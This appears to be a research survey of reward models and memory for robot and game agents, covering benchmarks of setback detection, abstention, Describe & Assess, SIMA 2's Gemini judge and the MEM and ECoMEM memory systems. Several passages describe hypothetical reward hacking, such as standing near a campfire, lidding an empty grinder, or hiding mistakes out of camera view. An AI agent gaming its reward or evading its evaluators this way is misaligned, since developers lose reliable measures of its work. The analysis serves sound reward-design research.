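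In one recording, a robot shelves a book and then sweeps the book and the shelf off the table at 19.6 seconds. The benchmark's score falls to 0. A second score, which keeps credit for completed actions even if the robot later undoes them, stays at 0.25. The two final scores differ in more than a third of the attempts.

All of the videos show robots handling objects, and none come from games. The median video lasts about 15 seconds and the longest lasts less than two minutes, which means few tasks depend on anything as far back as the lava at 0:40. The paper is also a preprint.

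### Four cases that ordinary tests miss

Liang and colleagues grouped videos into four suites. Each one separates two things that normally go together.

| Suite | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Action–effect | The robot makes a wiping motion with an empty gripper | Score it below an attempt that removes the stain |
| Semantic/ordered constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score it below an attempt that uses the right basket |
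| Persistence/reversal | The robot shelves a book, then knocks over the shelf | Withdraw the credit |
| Visibility | The robot places an object outside the camera's view | Decline to judge, or express more uncertainty |

In a successful demonstration, the motion has its intended effect, the object goes to the right place and stays there, and at least one camera usually shows it. A test set of only such demonstrations can't show which of these a reward model responds to.

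Adding natural failures provides only a limited test of whether a model recognizes undone progress. The benchmark's score changed in 17,381 one-second steps and fell in 1,702 of them. Of these falls, 863 came at the end of a failed attempt and 704 followed a drop or a failed release. Only 66, all from seven attempts, followed the loss of something the robot had already achieved. Another 54 followed a placement in the wrong location, and 15 followed an action that had no effect. A model could therefore detect 92% of the falls without recognizing any lost achievement or wrong placement. Wang, Niu and colleagues' ReSTEP dataset has 418 marked mistakes, but they include the same kinds, such as empty grasps and dropped objects.

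The 863 falls in score after failed attempts also partly reflect a scoring convention. The scoring program gives provisional credit while the robot is trying and withdraws it if the attempt fails, so the score can fall even when nothing physical has been undone.

Hidden views are much more common, at 36% of the videos, but other test sets rarely label them, and some remove them. For RoboRewardBench, a test set of 2,831 robot episodes, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues had a language model check their generated examples and reject any in which the details needed to judge success weren't visible. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the cases that would show how a reward model responds to missing evidence.

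### Which setbacks the models detect

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen were built to score robots, seven were general-purpose vision-language models, and one, Jev 1.14, returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers. The main test for most was whether their output moved in the same direction as the benchmark's score.

*Precision* for falls is the share of predicted falls that really happened. *Recall* is the share of real falls that the model predicted. If $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, the F1 score combines them:

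$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A model needs high precision and high recall to get a good F1. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls, so falls count for half of it even though only one step in ten is a fall.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a program that always answers "rising" is right 90.2% of the time, while the most accurate model tested reached 86.5%. The program's F1 is 0.949 for rises and 0 for falls, so its Macro-F1 is 0.474. Half of the 18 specialized models tested with a single camera had a lower Macro-F1.

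No model tracked falls in progress reliably. The highest Macro-F1 in the main single-camera test was 0.632, for GPT-6.1 Sol when it compared two frames at a time. It detected 36% of the falls, and about two thirds of the falls it reported hadn't happened. RoboReward left its score unchanged on 73% of the steps, because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. Most of the other specialized models changed their scores too readily, and the median one reported a fall on 25% of the steps in which the robot was making progress.

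Recall for a particular kind of fall in progress should be compared with a baseline, which is how often the model reports falls across all steps. A model that reports falls at random on 30% of steps will detect about 30% of the drops and 30% of the wrong placements. The general-purpose models detected drops and failed releases 10 to 36 percentage points more often than their own baselines, but for wrong placements the difference was never more than 4 points. A dropped object looks like a setback in almost any task, but a model has to check the instruction to tell that a product in the wrong basket isn't a success. In one video of a wrong placement, the score from Claude Opus 5.5 rose to full progress.

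Lost achievements were somewhat easier to detect. Robometer detected 55% of them, 40 points above its baseline. VLAC-Cut, which had the best F1 for falls among the specialized single-camera models, detected only 15%, 6 points above its baseline. These figures come from only seven attempts, so one unusual recording could change them a lot. In the bookshelf video, the scores of five of the nine plotted models dropped to nearly zero when the shelf fell, while PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended with higher scores than before.

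### Two frames or the whole video

The researchers queried the general-purpose models in two ways. In a *pair* query, the model gets two frames one second apart and classifies the second as closer to completing the task or further from it. In a *sequence* query, it gets one frame per second from the whole video, in order, and gives each a completion score from 0 to 100. The table shows how well the same models detected falls.

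| Model | Precision, pair | Recall, pair | Precision, sequence | Recall, sequence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% | 36% | 74% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | 33% | 70% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29% | 38% | 69% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20% | 21% | 68% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 46% | 32% | 8% |

All seven models had higher precision and lower recall with sequence queries. When GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its score within a sequence, it was usually right, but it missed three out of four cases where the score should have fallen.

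Liang and colleagues suggest that pair queries pick up local changes, whether real or not, while sequence queries smooth them out. The answer format must also account for part of the difference. A pair query allows only two answers, but a model answering a sequence query can give the same score twice in a row, which counts as a miss. The general-purpose models repeated a score on 16% to 61% of the steps. The experiment changed the number of frames and the answer format together, so it can't separate their effects.

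A pair query also contains no earlier history. The researchers propose comparing neighboring frames while giving the model the rest of the video, which might combine the recall of pair queries with the precision of sequence queries.

### When the camera misses the evidence

For 347 videos with partial or insufficient evidence, the benchmark also has a view of the same events with sufficient evidence. The next table compares Macro-F1 on the same steps, using sequence queries for the general-purpose models. RynnValue estimates the seconds left until the task is complete, and Flora-Rewarder grades attempts from 1 to 5.

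| Model | Sufficient view | Reduced view |
|---|---:|---:|
| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.337 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
| Robometer | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.551 | 0.511 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.494 | 0.498 |

Of 26 evaluators, 24 did worse with the reduced view. The exceptions were SOLE-R1, which hardly changed, and a model that scored below 0.22 with either view. All but six of the reduced views still show part of the evidence, so these drops don't measure the effect of hiding all of it.

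The researchers used 22 videos in which the task isn't visible at all. With pair queries, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress on 55% to 99% of the steps, and Jev did so on 96%. This is partly because the prompt required the models to choose the likelier direction even if the evidence was ambiguous, with no option to decline. "Rising" is also a good guess, since the robot was making progress in 182 of the 194 steps. But a training program would receive the same "rising" answer whether the model had guessed or had seen the progress.

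With sequence queries, the general-purpose models gave nearly constant scores when the task was out of view, with increases on at most 7.2% of steps. This response is more sensible, but the direction test counts it as an error because the hidden task was advancing. The researchers therefore recommend scoring such videos separately and counting an unchanged score or a refusal to judge as correct.

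The study's interfaces gave the models no way to report that the evidence was insufficient. The specialized models always return a score, and the prompts for the others require an answer. GPT-6.1 Sol might still recognize a missing view if the prompt allowed it to say so. A constant score is no substitute for that option, because a score that stays at zero could mean either that the robot did nothing or that the camera showed nothing.

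### Adding cameras

Extra cameras can recover the missing evidence if the model has separate inputs for them. On 804 videos from attempts filmed with three cameras, the four versions of Robo-Dopamine gained 0.07 to 0.10 in Macro-F1, and SOLE-R1 gained about 0.05 from one added camera. When the cameras were synchronized, all five models did better with a reduced main view plus the additional input than with a sufficient view alone. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into a single image, didn't benefit.

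The gain for Robo-Dopamine may be partly an artifact of the single-camera test. The model is built to take three different pictures, but in that test the researchers gave it the same picture three times. Some of the improvement could therefore come from using the model as intended.

The results for GPT-6.1 Sol do not have this problem. On 205 clips with three synchronized cameras, its Macro-F1 for pair queries rose from 0.635 with the main camera alone to 0.727 with all three. A majority vote over its separate answers for each camera reached about 0.68, so the model gained something from receiving the three views together. On sequence queries, however, majority voting did better than giving the model all three views at once, and this held for all four general-purpose models in this comparison.

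The choice of main camera also affects the models' judgments. On 18 clips, the researchers moved a different camera into the main position, so the models received the same pictures in a different arrangement, and compared the results with a rerun of the same input. For all seven models tested, swapping the cameras reduced agreement on the direction of change by 10 to 49 percentage points more than a rerun did. A developer who uses several cameras should therefore keep the arrangement fixed or average over several arrangements, because a change in the reward might otherwise reflect only the order of the pictures.

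### Good at picking attempts, poor at scoring steps

The same models are much better at judging whole attempts. In the 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Flora-Rewarder and Jev did so 75% of the time, and TOPReward did so 38% of the time, which is worse than chance.

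Final scores also work for selecting completed attempts. Every attempt in the top tenth by Robometer's scores was fully complete, compared with 93% for RoboReward and 47% for a random selection. Yet RoboReward had the lowest F1 for falls among the specialized models, at 0.072, so it can recognize a finished task at the end of a video without tracking how the robot got there.

A reward model that filters well can still give failed attempts high scores. The benchmark includes 34 failed attempts in which the robot's motion had no effect or broke a constraint in the instruction. Flora-Rewarder scored 3% of these at least as high as the median fully completed attempt at the same task. The share was 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for another model, VLAC-8B.

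Liang and colleagues conclude that the right test depends on how a developer will use the scores. Choosing the best of several recordings only requires ranking them correctly. An agent that trains on step-by-step rewards will learn to exploit errors in those rewards, so it needs a reward model that also detects setbacks and wrong placements.

### Models that can decline to answer

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressLM*, did let models decline to estimate progress. Their benchmark, Progress-Bench, contains 3,325 pictures from 240 robot recordings. A model receives a demonstration of a task, as pictures or written steps, and one picture from another moment. It has to estimate how much of the task is complete or answer "N/A" if the picture and the demonstration don't match. The researchers created the mismatches by altering only the picture or only the demonstration.

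A useful model has to decline unanswerable cases and answer the rest. A model that never declines has no false rejections but misses every unanswerable case. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the 14 models they tested handled unanswerable cases poorly. They also trained a small model, ProgressLM-3B, to find the closest step in the demonstration and then work out whether the picture comes before or after it. The training improved the model's handling of unanswerable cases, although it sometimes declined answerable ones.

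Some models made more false rejections when the picture came from a different camera than the demonstration. All cases in this table had a correct answer.

| Model | Wrongly declined, same camera | Wrongly declined, different camera |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| ProgressLM-3B | 0.1% | 11.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.5% | 51.3% |

InternVL3.5-38B seems to have treated an unfamiliar angle as a mismatch. When the researchers prompted it to reason in the same two stages as ProgressLM-3B, it answered more often, and its false rejections with a different camera fell to about 1%. But the error in its progress estimates rose by about half.

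Progress-Bench also tests a different kind of uncertainty from the kind a hidden view causes. Suppose the demonstration shows an agent picking up a key and opening a door, and the picture shows the agent at the door with a closed backpack. The picture matches the demonstration, so "N/A" would be wrong by the benchmark's rules, even though nobody can tell whether the key is in the backpack. Liang and colleagues make the same distinction and say that reward models should also be able to report missing evidence separately from a low score, become less confident as the evidence gets weaker, and request or select a better view. They mention two models that express uncertainty about progress, but nobody has tested whether that uncertainty depends on what the camera shows.

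A developer would also have to choose the reward for moments when the model declines to give a score. If declining counts as zero, the agent has a reason to stay on camera even when the task is elsewhere, which is a form of overjustification. If the reward stays at its last value, the agent can avoid a penalty by making its mistakes out of view. Neither benchmark tests these effects, because neither trains an agent.

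### Describing first, scoring second

Reward models can also fill gaps with events that never happened. Lee and colleagues examined mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google DeepMind trained partly on robot data. On RoboRewardBench, its grades were off by an average of 0.91 points on the five-point scale, which placed it 11th of 22 models. RoboReward 8B came first, with an average error of 0.67.

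In one recording, the robot tried to pull out a drawer but never got a secure grip, and the drawer stayed closed. The model still scored the attempt 5 out of 5. When the researchers prompted it for a detailed description of the video, its output described the gripper closing around the handle and dragging the box. In another attempt the robot did open the drawer, but the model scored it 2 out of 5, and its description ended with the gripper in front of the handle. In a third video, a toy monkey was still hanging above a towel at the end. The model's description included the robot putting the toy down, and it scored the attempt 5 out of 5.

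Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, argue that knowing the goal encourages this kind of error. As an illustration, they gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to reward the robot for *unfolding* the shirt. The model wrote a program that rewarded any change between frames. Their method, Describe & Assess, therefore separates the description from the score:

1. A vision-language model receives the video and the instruction and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
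2. In a separate query, a model describes what the robot does throughout the video. It receives the list of objects but not the instruction.
3. Another query supplies the instruction and the written description, without the video. The model first writes down what success would look like, then scores each moment against that criterion.

The list of objects was essential. The researchers tested the parts of the method by how well its final scores ranked attempts, using Kendall's tau. A single direct query scored 0.486. Hiding the instruction during the description lowered this to 0.343 because the descriptions left out objects that mattered. Adding the list of objects raised it to 0.546, and adding the success criterion as well raised it to 0.626. Adding only the success criterion to the direct query raised its score to 0.561. The gains stated in the paper's text are larger than those in its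 table.

On the team's own benchmark of 54 recordings, the full method scored 0.67, ahead of Robometer at 0.56 and RoboReward at 0.43. One task was to press a computer's enter key. The only sign of success was a brief change on the screen, which the last frame didn't show. Describe & Assess distinguished a successful press from a near miss, while Robometer gave them almost the same score. The full recording showed the screen change, and the written description passed that evidence to the scoring step.

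The scores also helped a robot learn to put fruit in a bowl. Before training, it kept picking up a toy ice cream cone and succeeded in 10% of attempts. After about 90 minutes of training with Describe & Assess, it succeeded every time. With TOPReward, which gave high scores to the cone as well as the banana, it succeeded in only 5% of attempts.

A model can invent events even when it isn't given the instruction. Lee and colleagues didn't mention the task either when they asked a model to describe the closed drawer, and it still described a successful pull. Memmel and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the description carry over to the score, and that precise distances are hard to put into words. To save time, they usually give the model about eight frames, so it can miss a brief event between frames.

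Their method still has to return a number when the evidence is missing. In early versions without a success criterion, the model often gave zeros throughout when it couldn't tell whether the robot had made progress, which would penalize an agent for a poor camera angle. The scoring step works from text, so a developer could let it report that the description leaves out whether the drawer opened, and then have the video examined again more closely. The researchers haven't tested this.

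## What full training runs in games and on robots show

Only a full training run shows how an agent responds to a reward model's mistakes. Several teams have used learned reward models to train agents in games, including the playhouse agents that learned from marked moments, but most of the tasks needed little memory. Robot researchers have recently built agents that remember for minutes, but they trained them on demonstrations instead of a reward model's scores.

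### One launch pad out of three

Jelley and colleagues used a small part of *Bleeding Edge*. At the start of a match, a player appears at one of four nearby points on an island and runs to one of three launch pads, which throw the player onto the main map. The run takes about ten seconds if the player makes no mistakes. People use all three pads, and the researchers wanted an agent that always takes the same one. They trained it in five steps:

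1. The agent learned to imitate players from 9,875 hours of recorded play, or more than a year, taken from 8,788 matches. Its context window held about three seconds.
2. It then imitated 300 selected runs, 100 to each pad. This raised the share of attempts that reached any pad from 56% to 89%.
3. The researchers recorded 2,400 new attempts by this agent and compared them, using 1,000 for training and 1,400 for testing. Reaching the chosen pad beat reaching another pad, which beat reaching none. Within each group, the faster attempt won.
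4. They trained a reward model on these comparisons.
5. The agent made 9,600 further attempts, which took about a day. The reward model gave each attempt a single score at the end.

The researchers run the recording through the agent from step 2 and give the reward model the 1,024 numbers that the agent's network computes at each time step, instead of raw pixels. A small network reduces these to three numbers per step, and another combines the numbers from all 100 steps into one score. The reward model therefore covers all ten seconds, while the agent has only the last three seconds. The researchers pad shorter recordings with black images, which also lets the model detect how long an attempt took, as it must because the comparisons favor faster attempts.

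Trained on about 100 comparisons, the reward model predicted more than 90% of the test comparisons correctly. Fifteen attempts are enough to produce that many pairs, and the researchers estimate that a person could label them in under an hour. Reward models that used random combinations of pixels instead of the agent's features did worse at every training set size. But the researchers kept the agent's features fixed, so if the agent's network discards a detail, the reward model can't recover it.

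When the chosen pad was the left one, every reward model, including the one trained on 100 comparisons, made the agent go left consistently. The right pad should have been equally easy, but after a day of training the agent reached it only about 40% of the time. The researchers plotted the earlier attempts and found that only 1% of the runs that had reached the right pad began at the starting points on the right. From those points the agent almost never tried the right pad, so it almost never received a reward for doing so. They fixed this by having the agent imitate the highest-scoring 20% of training attempts before step 5. With that addition and the best reward model, the agent reached the chosen pad nearly every time, whether it was left or right.

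The same imbalance seems to have misled the reward models that used random combinations of pixels. As the number of comparisons grew, their accuracy for the right pad fell to about 20%, much worse than guessing. Jelley and colleagues suspect that these models learned to prefer short runs from the bottom left starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to the right pad began. This resembles the key-and-door example, in which a reward model learns to reward arrivals from the south.

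The study shows that the whole procedure can work from pixels in a commercial game. It doesn't test a rater with a partial view, because a program computed the preferences from known outcomes. A person watching the full ten seconds would also have seen which pad the agent reached. In a real match, however, the best pad depends on where the opposing players are, which a player may have learned well before the run. A rater who saw only the run couldn't tell whether the player had chosen well or been lucky.

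### SIMA 2 and its Gemini judge

*SIMA 2* (2025), by the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, describes an agent that plays many 3D games with a keyboard and mouse. The team built it on a small version of Google's Gemini model. The agent receives the screen image, recent instructions and the text it has written itself, but not the game's internal state. The team acknowledges that the agent's memory is fairly short because a longer context window would slow its reactions.

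The team measured the agent's success in three ways. In research environments, a program checked the simulator's state. Commercial games rarely expose their state, so a program looked for on-screen text, certain pixel colors or certain actions instead. When neither method worked, five people independently rated each video, because raters don't always agree.

None of these methods can easily cover a new game with an open-ended list of tasks. The team therefore had Gemini models set the tasks and judge the attempts in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that was not in the agent's training data:

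1. One Gemini model, the task setter, proposes something the agent could probably do from its current position, such as picking up sticks. It can also take the agent's earlier scores into account and set more tasks in weak areas.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model receives a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100. Its written instructions give credit for completing the task and for avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of at least 50 counts as success.
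4. The agent trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The team adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores matched people's choices between pairs of attempts in a small dataset. They don't report the number of pairs or how often the judge agreed with people. They also don't report how many frames of each video the judge receives, so readers can't estimate how often it misses a brief event.

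In a first experiment, the agent initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task and averaged higher than people who had played the game for hours. But the judge that supplied these scores had also trained the agent. If the judge wrongly counted standing next to a campfire as putting it out, the agent could learn to stand there and its score would still rise.

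The second experiment provides more independent evidence, because the game determines whether a player has unlocked something. After training on tasks from the task setter, the agent followed a person's instructions through the game's technology tree, the order in which a player unlocks tools and buildings. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. The agent had clearly learned real skills, but this doesn't show that the judge was right about each task in the first experiment.

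The team also trained the agent in worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that produces a playable scene from a description or a picture. The agent trained in urban scenes, where its scores rose on nearly all tasks, often by 25 points or more. Its scores also rose on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes. Generated worlds have no game code that could confirm an outcome, so a person or a learned judge has to decide.

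Scoring an attempt on whether it avoids unnecessary actions is risky when the reason for an action is something that happened earlier. The task setter gives new instructions while the game keeps running, so an agent could see lava in the left tunnel during one task and take the long tunnel to avoid it during the next. If the judge's video starts with the second instruction, the detour will look unnecessary.

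An earlier instruction can matter as much as an earlier observation. In one demonstration, the team paired SIMA 2 with a larger Gemini model that reads recent video, tells the agent what to do next and writes a summary for its own later use. A user said, "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you." When the user later told the agent to jump, it correctly stayed on the ground. A judge who received only the word "jump" and the video that followed would have marked this as a failure.

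### Robots that remember for minutes

Robots can use the same combination of recent video and written notes. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, added both to π0.6, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They split the work between two policies:

$$\pi_{\text{high}}(l_{t+1}, m_{t+1} \mid o_t, m_t, g), \qquad \pi_{\text{low}}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-K:t}, l_{t+1}, g).$$

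The high-level policy takes the current observation $o_t$, the goal $g$ and a written note $m_t$ about what has happened so far. It outputs the next subtask $l_{t+1}$, such as "pick up the bowl", and an updated note $m_{t+1}$. The low-level policy takes the subtask and the observations from the last $K$ steps, and outputs a short series of movements $a_{t:t+H}$. In the experiments, the video memory covered up to 54 seconds with 18 frames, and the notes carried information through tasks of up to 15 minutes.

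To create training examples for the notes, the researchers gave a language model each recording's list of subtasks, marked as successful or failed, and asked it to keep only what would still matter later. For example, it could shorten a description of three bowls of different colors to "three bowls in the top right cabinet". A simpler version that kept a list of all past subtasks did much worse. An instruction such as "pick up the bowl" usually appears once in a demonstration, but a robot that keeps dropping the bowl adds the instruction to its list every time. The policy then has to act on lists of a kind that was rare in training. MEM's note stays the same until the robot succeeds.

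Leaving failed attempts out of the note helps the robot decide what to do next, but would make the note a poor basis for a reward that depends on those failures. One task is to open a refrigerator in at most four grasps, with no visible sign of which side the hinge is on. A reward model given only the note couldn't count the grasps.

The tasks show how differently success can depend on the past:

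| Task | What the robot has to remember | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | Which of four drawers a person put it in | Getting it out without opening a wrong drawer |
| Scoop coffee | How many scoops it has added | Exactly two scoops, with the lid back on |
| Unpack groceries | What its wrist camera showed inside the bag | Removing everything, then returning to the rest position |
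| Make a grilled cheese sandwich | How long each side has cooked | Points for assembling, cooking each side for 30 seconds to 3 minutes, flipping and plating |

Without memory, π0.6 could only guess. It found the object in 25% of attempts, as expected with four drawers, and added the right number of scoops in 50%. Two simpler kinds of memory helped with only some tasks. Averaging all past frames into one summary was enough for counting scoops but often failed when the robot had to track several mugs or groceries. A record of the robot's joint positions helped only when the missing information was about the robot itself. Only MEM's video memory did well on all the memory tasks.

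Each policy had only ten attempts per task. A policy with a 50% chance of success has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least eight times out of ten, so small differences between designs are weak evidence. But the advantage of memory appeared across many tasks, including two long ones in which the robot cleaned a kitchen or collected the ingredients and utensils for a recipe. The researchers removed each kind of memory in turn on these two tasks. Without video, the robot could get stuck washing the same plate because it couldn't tell how long it had been doing so. Without notes, it lost track of completed steps and of doors it had left open.

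Earlier researchers had often found that adding memory made robots worse at ordinary tasks, because the policies learned misleading patterns from the extra input. MEM matched the memoryless model on tasks such as folding shirts and building boxes, which Torne and colleagues credit to the variety of their training data. When they added the video memory only in the last stage of training, the robot used it much less effectively.

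### Memory benchmarks

Tests on real robots are slow, and every laboratory sets them up differently. *RoboMME* (2026) provides a common set of 16 tabletop tasks that require memory. The tasks fall into four groups, in which the robot has to count repetitions, remember which container covers an object, pick out an object it saw in an earlier demonstration, or copy a route. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists RoboMME with MIKASA-Robo and two other benchmarks that cover different ways a robot can depend on its past.

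Liu and colleagues tested their system, ECoMEM, on all 16 memory-dependent tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four tasks in each group.

| Policy | Counting | Hidden objects | Earlier references | Imitation | All tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| π0.5, without memory | 28.8 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 8.8 | 17.9 |
| With sampled past frames | 65.2 | 25.1 | 36.3 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
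| ECoMEM | 84.2 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| People | 88.5 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 90.5 |

Past frames helped much more with counting than with hidden objects. In *RoboMME*'s own experiments, too, no single kind of memory was best for every task. Symbolic memory, such as written subgoals, worked well for counting, while visual memory was crucial for tasks that depended on motion and timing.

ECoMEM stores a list of facts, such as "the cube is inside the left container", instead of camera frames. Fixed rules update the list using object detectors and the robot's own sensors. For example, if the camera loses sight of an object, its last known location stays on the list. An event counts once even if it is visible in many frames. When a person demonstrates the task first, the demonstration doesn't count toward the robot's progress. Liu and colleagues chose fixed rules because training a policy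 to copy an expert's actions doesn't teach it which facts to remember. On two tasks with a real robot, ECoMEM succeeded in 68 of 79 attempts, compared with 5 of 58 for the model without memory.

Zhang and colleagues added a similar list of facts to an existing robot system without further training, and reached 67.2% on RoboMME. The planner and controller stayed the same, so the gain came from the added layer, which includes its own perception tools as well as the memory. When the researchers removed one type of fact, such as progress counts or routes, success dropped sharply on the tasks that used it and changed little on most others. The gains in this paper and in Liu and colleagues' paper are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues report a baseline of 32.7% without memory, while Liu and colleagues report 17.9% for π0.5.

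### When nothing can check the outcome

RoboMME's tasks run in a simulator that stores the position of every object, so a program can check whether the robot uncovered the right cube even if no camera shows it. In a real kitchen, a person has to watch the robot. To score the drawer task, that person has to know which drawer held the object and whether the robot opened a wrong one first. Watching also takes a long time, because a single attempt at cleaning the kitchen can last 15 minutes.

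MEM and ECoMEM avoid this problem during training because their policies learn by copying recorded behavior and corrections. The person demonstrating the drawer task already knows which drawer to open. Zhang and colleagues don't train their policy at all. But a robot that improves by trial and error, as SIMA 2 did in *ASKA*, needs a score for every attempt, and the judge that scores it has to remember whatever the task's rule depends on.

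Suppose a developer trains a robot to scoop coffee into a grinder, using a reward model that receives only the last few frames of each attempt. Those frames show the grinder with its lid on and look the same whether the robot added two scoops, five or none. The quickest way to earn the reward is therefore to put the lid on without adding any coffee. Frames from the whole attempt would help, but only if they were close enough together in time to show every scoop.

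The developer could give the reward model a list of facts like ECoMEM's. The robot and the reward model both need the number of scoops, but if they shared one list, any error in it would affect both. If the list missed the second scoop, the robot would add a third and the reward model would score that as correct. A kitchen scale under the grinder would reveal the mistake, because it doesn't depend on the cameras or the list.

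### Tracing a failure to one observer

The three systems differ in what each observer receives:

| System | Input to the agent | Who or what decides on success | Input to the learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bleeding Edge* agent | The last 32 frames | A program that knows the pad and the time taken | The whole attempt, through the agent's features |
| SIMA 2 in *ASKA* | Recent frames, instructions and its own text | The reward model, adjusted to match human choices | A video of the attempt |
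| MEM | Up to 54 seconds of video and a written note | Written scoring rules | None |

A successful run shows that the parts work together on that task, but a low success rate doesn't show which part failed. The 40% success rate at the right launch pad could have been blamed on a reward model that couldn't recognize the pad, or on an agent whose three-second memory was too short. Jelley and colleagues found the cause only by checking where the successful runs had started. They repeated the training with the agent from step 1, whose runs were more varied. It learned more slowly and less reliably, but it reached the left and right pads about equally well, which supports their explanation.

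Torne and colleagues changed the robot's memory and kept the scoring rules the same, so their comparisons are easier to interpret. Neither Jelley and colleagues nor the SIMA Team ran the equivalent test for the judge, in which the same agent is trained on the same tasks and only the amount of the past the judge receives changes. In *ASKA*, for example, one judge could receive only the current attempt and another could also receive the previous few minutes. The researchers would then have to compare the two agents using the game's own records, because each judge would give higher scores to the agent trained on its scores.

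An independent measurement can also help locate the fault within a single run. Suppose the scale shows that the coffee robot keeps adding the wrong amount. If the reward model gives those attempts low scores, it is detecting the mistake, and the developer should look at the robot's memory or how it explores. If it gives them high scores, the fault lies with the reward model or the people who trained it, and comparing the raters' labels with the scale readings would show which. If the labels are wrong too, the raters' clips probably didn't show every scoop.
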